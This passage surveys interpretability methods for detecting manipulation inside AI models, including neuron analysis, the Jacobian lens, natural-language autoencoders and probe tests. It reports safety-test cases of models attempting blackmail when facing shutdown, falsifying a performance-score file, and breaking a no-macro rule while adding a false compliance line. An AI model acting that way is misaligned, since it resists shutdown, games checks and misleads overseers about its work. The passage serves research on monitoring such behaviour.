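Researchers developed autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed hopeless to interpret. In a transformer, a neuron is one unit inside a layer's MLP block, the part that processes each position separately. Many neurons responded to apparently unrelated things, and superposition was the standard explanation. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that researchers misread this evidence.

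The best-known case was a neuron in the early image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now attributes this to a V shape they share. Cammarata thinks most other mixtures have a similar explanation, in which a neuron learns to detect one thing and then gradually shifts to related things. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

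A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts the two poles separately. In the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related ones, and about 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata says these preliminary estimates depend on how far one counts weak activations and on what one considers a single thing. The second choice matters a great deal for manipulation, because people disagree about what manipulation is.

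Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on another Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step in the parts of the model they studied raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only that description, a judge could distinguish passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.

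However, random text is an easy comparison. A description such as "pressure to decide quickly" would distinguish a manipulative sales letter from a recipe, but the safeguard has to distinguish the manipulative letter from an honest one with a real deadline. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 fired on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron made the word "John" more likely. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

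*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers currently understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has many more neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many at each step as the smallest. Bigger models may therefore take much longer to interpret even if their neurons are just as clean.

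The neuron results don't necessarily contradict the mathematics of crowding. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects networks to compress features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that compression is much more necessary in the residual stream. Probes and autoencoders are often applied to the residual stream, so they could face severe crowding even if Cammarata is right about neurons.

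In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text without further training. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

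A neuron that represents a single concept also may not represent manipulation. Shone and Dunlap found that recalling a single fact involves many neurons, most of which represent something related to that fact. A plan to mislead a funder could likewise involve separate neurons for budgets, deadlines and praise, all of which an honest application needs too.

### Concepts without a human name

Labelled examples and readable descriptions require people to already have a word for what they are looking for, but a capable planner might discover a way of influencing people that nobody has named. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for unnamed concepts in AlphaZero, a chess program that became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without training on human games.

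AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, with a neural network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. Schut and colleagues compared the line of play it preferred with lines that the search had considered and judged worse. If AlphaZero prefers a line because of some concept, that concept should be more strongly present along it. Let *zₜ⁺* be the network's activation after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *zₜ⁻* the activation at the same point in a worse one. They looked for the vector *v* that minimises

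‖*v*‖₁, subject to *v* · *zₜ⁺* ≥ *v* · *zₜ⁻* at every step *t*.

Here ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *v*, and keeping it small removes irrelevant parts of the activation. In practice the inequality needs a margin, since *v* = 0 would otherwise satisfy it. When AlphaZero chooses a line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

Schut and colleagues first tested the method on concepts that have names. Vectors for the presence of particular pieces satisfied the inequalities on 99% of new examples. The figure was about 92% for themes from a collection of strategic exercises and about 76% for concepts from the chess engine Stockfish. Ten positions were often enough to find a good vector for the presence of a piece.

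Without names for the candidate concepts, they needed another way to tell a real concept from an accident of one position, so they tested whether each concept's vector could be used to teach another model. They picked out positions that exemplified the concept and trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero to imitate the final version on some of them. If the concept was real, this student should improve on the remaining positions, and by more than it would after training on random positions. They also required that the student had seldom chosen the final version's move before training. This stage ruled out 97.6% of the candidates.

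To find concepts that were new to people, the researchers compared activations from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games with activations from as many positions in human games. They kept a vector only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games could, which removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both stages.

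Finally, four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in some of them, and then tried new ones. All four improved. In one position, most strong players would capture on the side of the board where they are attacking, while AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side. The sample was small, but these players could learn such ideas from examples even though chess had no words for them.

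The method suits a planner because it uses the planner's own choices as labels. A team could compare the plans the solar cell planner preferred with the ones it rejected and look for whatever the preferred plans have more of. If one of the resulting vectors were most active in plans that change a funder's mind, the team would have a candidate to examine without having to define manipulation. It would also be useful to look for whatever the preferred plans have less of, since a planner that misleads people has to avoid their suspicion.

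Two features of chess made the work easier. First, AlphaZero's search uses the exact rules of the game, so it compares continuations that could really occur, whereas a planner with a learned world model compares predictions that may be wrong. Second, researchers can test a chess concept by checking whether a student who learns it plays better moves. The corresponding test for a tactic of influence would be whether a student model that learns it gets better at getting money from funders. A team could run that test on simulated funders, but success would show only that the tactic works, and people would still have to study the examples to decide whether it was manipulation.

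## Locating a concept by translating activations into words

Several recent methods translate an activation directly into words, so they need neither labelled examples nor a feature dictionary. They work best on language models, which already turn activations into words to generate text. Because the translations are easy to read, people can easily believe them even when they are wrong.

### How the Jacobian lens works

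*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which describes an activation by the words it makes a model more likely to output, immediately or later.

A language model finishes each step by multiplying its last activation by a fixed matrix, *W*_U, which has one row for each token in its vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. The simplest way to read an earlier activation, called the logit lens, is to multiply it by the same matrix, as if the layers in between did nothing. This works well in late layers but often produces gibberish in earlier ones, because the layers in between change how the model stores information.

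The Jacobian lens allows for those layers. If a researcher slightly increases one number in an activation at layer *l*, the change passes through the later layers and shifts the numbers in the final activation, both at the same position in the text and at later positions. The Jacobian is the table of these sensitivities, with one entry for each pair of an earlier number and a final number. Gurnee and colleagues calculated it throughout 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long, and averaged the results to get one matrix for each layer:

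*Jₗ* = E[∂*z*(*t′*) / ∂*hₗ*(*t*)].

Here *hₗ*(*t*) is the activation at layer *l* and position *t*, and *z*(*t′*) is the final activation at position *t′*. E averages over all the passages, all positions *t*, and all positions *t′* from *t* onwards. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, *z* comes from the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the readings noisier.

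To read an activation, they calculate

softmax(*W*_U norm(*Jₗhₗ*)).

Multiplying by *Jₗ* estimates what the later layers would typically do with the activation. The function norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The reading is the list of tokens with the largest shares.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues call the averaging "the conceptual heart of the method". Suppose that a small push along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.4 in each of four passages. In only one of them, which includes a question about how many legs the animal has, the push also raises the score of "eight" by 1.2. From that passage alone, "eight" looks like the better label. Averaged over all four, the increase is 0.4 for "spider" and 0.3 for "eight".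 With 1,000 passages, any one question has almost no effect on the average, which then shows what the activation makes the model ready to output in general.

*J-Space* (2026), a tutorial on Hugging Face, compares the two lenses on a small Gemma model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layer 22 to layer 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it.

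### Whether the model uses what the lens finds

Each token has its own direction at each layer, so researchers can swap one concept for another without changing the rest of the activation. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". When they swapped "spider" for "ant" in the activations, the answer changed from 8 to 6, although neither animal's name appeared in the prompt or the answer.

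They also tested whether one swap would work for many questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and number words, swaps produced the matching answer in 76 of 192 trials at ordinary strength and 101 at double strength. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the reading, as with number words. The successes are good evidence that different computations share some of these directions, but a safety team using ordinary-strength swaps to change what a planner was thinking about would fail more often than not.

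The lens also covers only a small part of each activation. About 25 token directions are typically active at once, and together they account for no more than 10% of the variation in the activations. When Gurnee and colleagues obtained directions for concepts by another method, only 6% to 7% of a typical direction's variance lay along the token directions. Yet that small part had most of the influence on what the model reported. Swapping it for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the rest was swapped.

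Much of the remainder concerns grammar and other routine matters, but some of it is information that the model uses but isn't ready to report. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". The model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. In another experiment, the model broke lines of text at about the right width, which requires some record of their length, but numbers appeared in the readings only when answering a question required the count.

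Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could bypass the lens in the same way if a model had practised it enough. If the solar cell planner had written thousands of exaggerated progress reports, exaggerating might have become as automatic as breaking a line, and the lens readings might then contain no word for it.

### What the lens found in safety tests

The researchers used the lens on a version of the blackmail test in which Sonnet 4.5 reads emails showing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. The lens's top words included "leverage" and "scandal" as the model read the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown announcement. These words appeared before the model had written anything.

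An alarm triggered by "leverage" would probably have been false, though, because the model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 ordinary runs. Anyone who reads those emails can see they would be useful to a blackmailer. The translation shows that the model noticed the opportunity, and possibly that it considered using it, but not that it planned to.

The words "fake" and "fictional" also appeared, which suggests the model represented the scenario as a possible test. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for these and related words from the middle layers and ran the test again. The model then said it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds.

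Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic invited to review the work, accepts its main claims in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* and calls the lens a "useful (but limited)" tool for investigating odd behaviour. He is less convinced by the blackmail experiment. Removing the direction for a word such as "test" may just make the model less likely to write the word, and what a model writes affects what it does next. He still expects part of the effect to be real, because the model never attempted blackmail in the unaltered runs, even when it hadn't mentioned a test.

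Nanda was more impressed by a case in which an auditor had shown Claude Opus 4.5 fake search results about Anthropic. The model ignored them without explanation. The lens returned "fake", "injection" and "fraud" as the model read them, which suggests that the model took the results for a prompt injection, an attempt to hide instructions in its input. Nanda would not have thought of that explanation himself. He expects the lens to be better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them, because it is likely to miss some concepts and report others wrongly.

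A commenter on the review tested a lens on a small Qwen model that sometimes followed hidden hints without admitting it. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting these cases, and a simple method based on word frequencies scored 0.690. The difference was below the minimum the commenter had set in advance, so it isn't clear that the lens was better than reading the transcript. However, the lens did not find hidden behaviour in control examples that contained none.

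### "Manipulation" without a person

In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the file that held the score instead of improving the system. While the model was typing false percentiles, the lens returned "manipulation" at a fragment of a field name. In the sentence where the model decided to make the edit, the lens returned "realistic", which Gurnee and colleagues think reflects an intention to make the false data look plausible.

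"Manipulation" was an apt word because the model was manipulating data, but the model wasn't flattering or pressuring anyone in the task, or talking anyone out of a decision. Anyone who later relied on the file would be misled. The model may have represented this too, but neither word shows that it did.

A list of words doesn't show how the concepts fit together. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "spider", "legs" and "eight", which could all appear in a reading without showing how the model relates them. Similarly, "manipulation" doesn't specify who is manipulating whom, or whether the target is a person. In a reading from the solar cell planner, the word could mean that the planner intends to mislead the funder, suspects the funder of misleading it, or is reformatting a table of measurements.

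Researchers could narrow down what the direction means by checking how active it is in other situations. If it were just as active when the model cleaned up a spreadsheet honestly, it would mean something close to "altering data". If it were also active when the model flattered a funder but not when it gave the funder plain advice, it would be closer to the concept the safeguard needs.

An alarm triggered by the word "manipulation" would have stopped the model from falsifying the score, whatever the word meant. But deleting the direction might impair the planner's work with data and leave its ability to flatter a funder intact.

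Similarly, a searcher could mistake the assistant's reactions for the user's feelings. While Sonnet 4.5 was reading the message from the user who had taken a dangerous dose of Tylenol, the lens returned "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". In the version of the model before assistant training, it returned "pain", "now" and "feels". Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern with users who mentioned a bereavement, and concluded that assistant training fills the readings with the assistant's own reactions.

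### Concepts without a token

The lens outputs only single tokens from the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection" comes out as two separate tokens, which the reader has to connect. "Manipulation" evidently has its own token in Claude's vocabulary, but "giving only the figure that favours the newer tablet" does not, so the lens would probably return some loosely related words for it, or nothing recognisable. Gurnee and colleagues have extended the method to short phrases but think the extension needs more work.

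The concepts a lens can show depend on the model's vocabulary. Nanda and two junior researchers built a lens for Qwen 3.6 using only 25 passages, and reproduced several of Anthropic's results. Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens, some of which express a whole phrase. Tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" appeared when the model read something ambiguous, such as the first line of a poem that hadn't been introduced as one. When the researchers suppressed the directions for these tokens, the model became worse at identifying the kind of text it was reading. Nanda suspects that English-language models have similar representations that their lenses cannot show because no single English token expresses them.

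Readings are also mostly noise in the first third of a model's layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers lack content that is ready to be put into words or store it in a form that the averaged Jacobian can't translate. Even in the middle layers, they can't make sense of some readings.

### Descriptions that can rebuild the activation

A sentence can describe what a single word cannot, such as who intends to mislead whom. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of language models to write such descriptions. One model, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

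‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²,

where *V* is the verbalizer and *R* is the reconstructor. The description has to contain enough information to recover the activation, just as the active features do in a sparse autoencoder.

Both models start as copies of the model under study. Because a new verbalizer writes nonsense when given an activation, the researchers first train it on summaries of text written by Claude. They measure success by the share of variation in the activations that the reconstructor recovers. The first stage of training reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the full method reaches 0.6 to 0.8.

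This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. Some early runs without the summaries produced garbled text while the reconstructions improved. To check for a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

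The researchers also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. Opus 4.6 was partway through a couplet that it would normally end with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, rebuilt activations from both versions, and pushed the model in the direction of the difference. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

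A second edit is more convincing because it didn't mention the new answer. In one test, the system prompt rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 42 when a user asked for an odd number. After the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model to match, it was much more likely to give an odd number. This suggests that the description had captured a belief that affected the model's choice.

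The descriptions still contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean history, one description referred to a specific historical source that the passage never mentioned. Statements about a passage's general theme were correct more often than statements about names or quotations, and statements that recurred at several nearby positions were more reliable. On average, deleting a true statement harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual statements. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training.

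Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured these errors by comparing the descriptions with the text the model had read. They could not use this comparison to check statements about what the model believed or intended, which are the statements a search for manipulation depends on.

In a blackmail test similar to the one described above, Opus 4.6 refused to blackmail anyone and never mentioned a test. A description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". A search of the descriptions for "manipulate" would find this one, although the model was the supposed victim. The full phrase makes that clear, unlike the lens's single word. But the verbalizer gets specific details, such as who did what to whom, wrong more often than themes. An investigator could reasonably trust that the activation had something to do with manipulation, and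 should be less sure of the roles.

Another case is closer to the solar cell planner's misleading report. Claude Mythos Preview had been told to complete a task without using macros, which are shortcuts that run several commands at once. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about how someone would grade the task and saw the line as a way to mislead them, though it had written neither thought down. The false line is good evidence of deception even without the descriptions, but they suggest whom the model may have meant to deceive and why.

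To check whether the descriptions reflect something real in the model, the researchers varied how likely it was to suspect a test. They made artificial prompts more realistic, compared tests with real use, and steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested. Descriptions that mentioned testing became more or less common as expected, although some of the changes were small. A similar check for manipulation would vary whether the model gains by misleading someone, for example by giving the corrupt doctor a fee in half the conversations. If the descriptions mentioned misleading the patient only when there was a fee, they would be much more credible.

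The method takes too much compute to run all the time. It generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every position in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer. A developer could therefore scan everything with the lens or a probe, and generate descriptions only for passages that look suspicious.

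Gurnee and colleagues compared the two methods by giving their outputs to an AI investigator, which judged 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was thinking in six transcripts. The lens did about as well as the descriptions on four transcripts. On a transcript about cheating for a reward, the lens scored 4.5 out of 10 and the descriptions scored 10, partly because the lens produced "reward" and a few other words that did not show whether the model knew what it was doing. However, the correct answers came from an earlier study that had used the descriptions, so the comparison favoured the descriptions and measured how far the two methods agree rather than how often either is right.

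### Asking questions about an activation

An investigator doesn't choose what a verbalizer's description covers, so it may leave out what they want to know. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer specific questions about an activation, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Karvonen and colleagues, who coined the term, found that oracles give better answers if they are first trained to reconstruct the text around an activation.

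Researchers train oracles on cases where they know the answer. In one example, a user asks an assistant to include a paradox about quantum mechanics in its next reply. The oracle receives an activation from the conversation and answers a question about how the assistant will engage the user. This works for instructions that researchers have planted, but they don't know the correct answer when a model forms a plan by itself. An oracle trained on planted instructions may not generalise to such plans.

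Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and tested them on new tasks. Rewording a question could change their scores by 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked to explain a model's answer to a question about bypassing electronic locks, produced a confident but made-up story about memorable brand names. An oracle could also guess from the question itself. If an investigator asks, "Is the planner trying to manipulate the funder?", the oracle could answer yes because the question makes it plausible. A verbalizer's mention of manipulation is better evidence when nobody asked about it.

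Predictive Concept Decoders, developed by Huang and colleagues, restrict the information the answering model receives. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that the activation first passes through a small set of learned concepts, and the answer depends on which of them are active. If the answer is "the planner intends to mislead the funder", an investigator can check whether the active concepts support it. If they concern only budgets and deadlines, the answer is probably a guess.

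This makes some, but not all, invented answers easier to catch. The concepts are learned, so they can have the same faults as the entries in a sparse autoencoder, such as a misleading label or the absence of a rare concept. If the set contains a concept for persuasion but none for manipulation, the decoder could describe honest and dishonest funding applications in the same way.

### A world model with no vocabulary

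All these experiments used language models. A world model like the one in Dreamer predicts observations and rewards, and has no vocabulary matrix for translating its activations into words. The averaging would still work, since a researcher can calculate how an early activation affects any later prediction, but finding a replacement for *W*_U is difficult.

One option is to use whatever the model does predict. If the solar cell planner's world model predicts next year's budget, the team could average each activation's effect on that prediction over many simulated futures. This would give the team a direction that means something like "tends to raise the budget". If the model also predicted what the funder would say, the team could look for directions that change the funder's stated opinion. Neither kind of direction would distinguish an honest report from an exaggerated one.

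IRIS, the Atari world model, predicts frames as tokens, so the lens would need little change to work on it. The lens would translate activations into tokens that represent pieces of a picture instead of words. These tokens might show where the model expects the ball to go, but none would represent what the opponent believes unless that belief showed up on the screen.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that language models may favour representations tied to words because they can produce only words. If so, Gurnee and colleagues expect that a model that also generates images could develop similar representations tied to images. By the same reasoning, a planner that controls a laboratory might store its intermediate steps as actions and measurements. Nanda worries that if language models are trained to reason in vectors instead of text, their representations may drift away from what human language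 can easily express.

Natural-language autoencoders are more promising here because they don't require the target model to produce text. They need only an activation and a description from which it can be reconstructed. But the verbalizer could no longer start as a copy of the target. Developers would have to connect a separate language model to the world model and train it on descriptions of simulated episodes, written by people or other AI systems. If the writers described a scene as "the funder is impressed", the verbalizer would learn to use that phrase, whether or not the world model represents anything like being impressed.

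If the activations could be reconstructed well from the descriptions, the descriptions would carry most of the information in the activations, and paraphrasing them would still expose any private code. But even for language models, current descriptions leave 20% to 40% of the variation unexplained, and that part could easily include a form of influence with no English name.

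## Verifying that a candidate is the right representation, and the only one

Suppose a team has found a direction in the solar cell planner that is more active in misleading plans than in honest ones. The team still has to show that the direction represents manipulation, that the planner uses it, and that the planner has no other representation of manipulation. Researchers have reasonable tests for the first two claims but no good test for the third in a large network. Any plan to delete manipulation depends on that third claim.

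### Five tests of a candidate

The tests below run from the weakest to the strongest.

| Test | What a pass rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding: a probe predicts the label on new examples | That the activations carry no information about the label | The probe may respond to something that merely accompanies manipulation |
| Scrambled labels: the same probe does badly on random labels | That the probe could have fitted any labels at all | Anything that accompanies manipulation in the real examples |
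| Transfer: the probe works in settings absent from its training | That it relies on a quirk of one collection of examples | A confound that all the settings share |
| Intervention: changing the direction changes what the model does | That the model ignores the direction | Other directions may do the same job, and the change may disturb unrelated features |
| Prediction: the interpretation correctly forecasts behaviour nobody has tested | That researchers fitted the interpretation to results they already had | Behaviour far from anything they predicted |

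Decoding is weak evidence because even a network with random weights preserves a lot of information about its input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) replaced all the weights in BERT, a language model, with random numbers. A probe could still predict better than chance whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested a great many regions without correcting for chance results.

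A search for manipulation can easily go wrong in the same way. If a team tests 1,000 irrelevant directions and accepts any result that luck would produce less than 5% of the time, it will accept about 50 of them. A stricter threshold removes most of these. The team should also repeat the whole search on a copy of the planner with random weights, which shows how much of the result comes from the input alone.

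Scrambled labels test whether the probe itself is too flexible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a probe's selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on random labels.

In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes on 13 language models sorted examples into three classes with an accuracy of 0.69 to 0.91. When the researchers shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to about 0.33, the level expected from guessing.

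How much a scrambled-label control proves depends on how researchers scramble the labels. If they shuffle the training labels and test on fresh examples, almost any probe will fall to chance, because there is nothing to learn. Hewitt and Liang, who introduced the control in 2019, gave each word a random label and used the same label in training and testing, so a flexible probe could score well by memorising the list. If a probe scores 0.90 on the real labels and 0.85 on these random ones, most of its score could come from memorisation. Neither version can show that a probe detects hostility instead of manipulation, because scrambling breaks the labels' link to both.

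Testing probes on new kinds of scenario is better at exposing such confounds. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) kept entire types of scenario out of its probes' training data, so they could not succeed by recognising familiar events. A team could train a manipulation probe on funding applications and sales letters, then test it on medical advice. The test should include at least one setting where the usual pattern is reversed, with charming manipulators and blunt honest advisers. A failure is harder to interpret, because a probe may fail even when the model has a shared direction. Ying and colleagues found one that probes trained in a single area had missed.

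### What a probe reads and what a model uses

A probe can pass all these tests even if what it reads has little effect on the model's behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to judge factual statements wrongly. They used a known truth probe, which separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. They then ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder by how closely each one aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each one.

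Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists. Removing these shared features changed up to 27% of the model's answers, while removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading much more than removing the shared ones did. If a team deleted probe-only features like these from the planner, the manipulation alarm's reading would drop, but the planner would behave much as before.

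Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18% of the answers, but the features most aligned with a probe don't necessarily drive the behaviour. When Tiwari and colleagues also considered how strongly each feature was active, they found a set of 16 that changed almost as many answers as the whole direction. They tested one model on one task, so it isn't clear how much a feature's alignment with a probe usually differs from its effect on behaviour.

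An intervention can also show that a direction is an important cause of a behaviour but not the only one. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), researchers removed a direction at all 80 layers of a model to suppress a behaviour they call derailing. Derailing fell from 21 to 9 cases out of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 out of 50 in the other. The direction evidently accounts for most of the derailing, but something else causes the remaining cases.

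### Features with misleading labels

Researchers usually check a feature's label by strengthening or weakening the feature once. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, tried a range of strengths instead. One feature in a small Gemma model was labeled as representing chatbots' disclaimers about being an AI. With the feature unaltered, 97% of answers to introspective questions contained such a disclaimer. When the researchers pushed the feature in the negative direction, 61% did, and every answer used a collective "we", up from 6%. The text was as fluent as usual.

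The label correctly described when the feature was active, but someone who relied on it would not have predicted the "we". A similar feature in a Qwen model replaced disclaimers with musings, though most of those answers were repetitive. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no other coherent switch of this kind. They explain that the Qwen model's text was already breaking down at the strengths that changed its style, so the result doesn't show how common such switches are. A team with a feature labelled "manipulation" should still test it at several strengths before trusting the label.

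In May 2026, Anthropic reported preliminary evidence that a feature's connections can help reveal its effects. Two features in one model were active on the word "green" and promoted nearly the same words. When researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the second did not change it. The second feature fed into later features for hex codes, the six-character codes that represent colours in web pages.

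The researchers then tested whether seeing downstream connections helps in general. They made ten groups of three to five similar features, with only one feature in each group affecting the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the features in each group. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions and 0.355 when it also saw the downstream connections. The improvement is modest, and 0.355 is still much closer to guessing than to perfect.

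The method also helped in a version of the blackmail test. Several features in Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to represent desperation, but only one had connections that suggested acting on it, while the others led to features for discussing it. Only that one made the model attempt blackmail when strengthened. A search for manipulation will probably find both kinds of feature, because people write about manipulation much more often than a planner needs to carry it out.

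### Predicting what nobody has tested

The hex-code feature also provides an example of the strongest test. If the feature represents green as a code, suppressing it should change the answer to a question about the code. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue. They had used the interpretation to predict correctly where an apparently useless feature would matter. A label such as "green things" would not have led them to that question.

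The team studying the solar cell planner should write down its predictions before running the experiment. Suppose the team found the candidate direction by comparing exaggerated reports with honest ones. If the direction represents an intention to mislead the funder, strengthening it should also produce reports that leave out bad results, a kind of report the team did not use to find it. The direction should also become less active when the funder can see the laboratory's measurements directly, since misleading the funder would be pointless. If strengthening the direction only makes the planner's numbers larger, it probably represents exaggeration or optimism.

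### Why removing a representation may change nothing

Suppose a number *m* is 1 when the planner intends to mislead the funder and 0 when it doesn't. The network stores *m* along two directions, *u* and *v*, and later layers use whichever reading is larger. When *m* is 1, removing the directions has these effects:

| Directions removed | Reading along *u* | Reading along *v* | Value that later layers use |
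|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *u* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *v* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *u* and *v* | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A team that removes only *u*, then only *v*, and sees no change either time would conclude that neither matters, although both carry *m*. Removing an irrelevant direction would also have changed nothing.

In GPT-2, an early language model, some attention heads compensate when others are removed. Given the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and three heads help to write that name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the correct name normally scores 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Removing all three heads changes that margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of all these heads' separate effects.

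Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of the intact network cannot always distinguish a backup from an irrelevant component, because the two can match in their activations, in how sensitive the output is to them, and in the effect of removing them. They therefore measure each candidate's effect before and after removing the main components, and look for candidates whose effect grows. In the example above, removing *v* has an effect of 0 when *u* is present and 1 after *u* is removed, whereas removing an irrelevant direction has an effect of 0 both times. In GPT-2, this method ranked the known backups above other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact network.

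The method has to start from the main components, and it can miss a concept with more than two copies. If the planner also stored *m* along a third direction, removing *v* after *u* would still have no effect, because one copy would remain. The team would have to remove two copies before removing the last one had any effect. With 1,000 candidate directions, there are 499,500 pairs to try and about 166 million sets of three.

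A check that takes less work is to train a new probe on the altered activations after removing *u*. The new probe would find *m* along *v*. *Refit the Probe* (2026) recommends this check in its title, and its subtitle is "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". The new probe would also find copies that the planner never uses, so it is better at showing what might remain than at showing what affects the planner.

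Removing a concept can have a weak effect even when the model has no spare copy of it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent compensation comes from counterweights, components that oppose a signal all the time. Suppose a concept adds 3 to the score of a misleading plan, and a later component subtracts 1 in response. Removing the concept also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 2 and the concept looks less important than it is. The counterweight is not a second representation of manipulation, so searching for one would waste time.

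To test the idea, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons in each of four language models that carried just over half the effect on whether the model judged a statement true or false. They varied the signal in these neurons by degrees instead of simply deleting it. If *λ* is the strength of the signal, from 1 in the unaltered model to −1 when they reversed it, a later component's contribution *E* followed a straight line:

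*E*(*λ*) = *own* + *γλ*.

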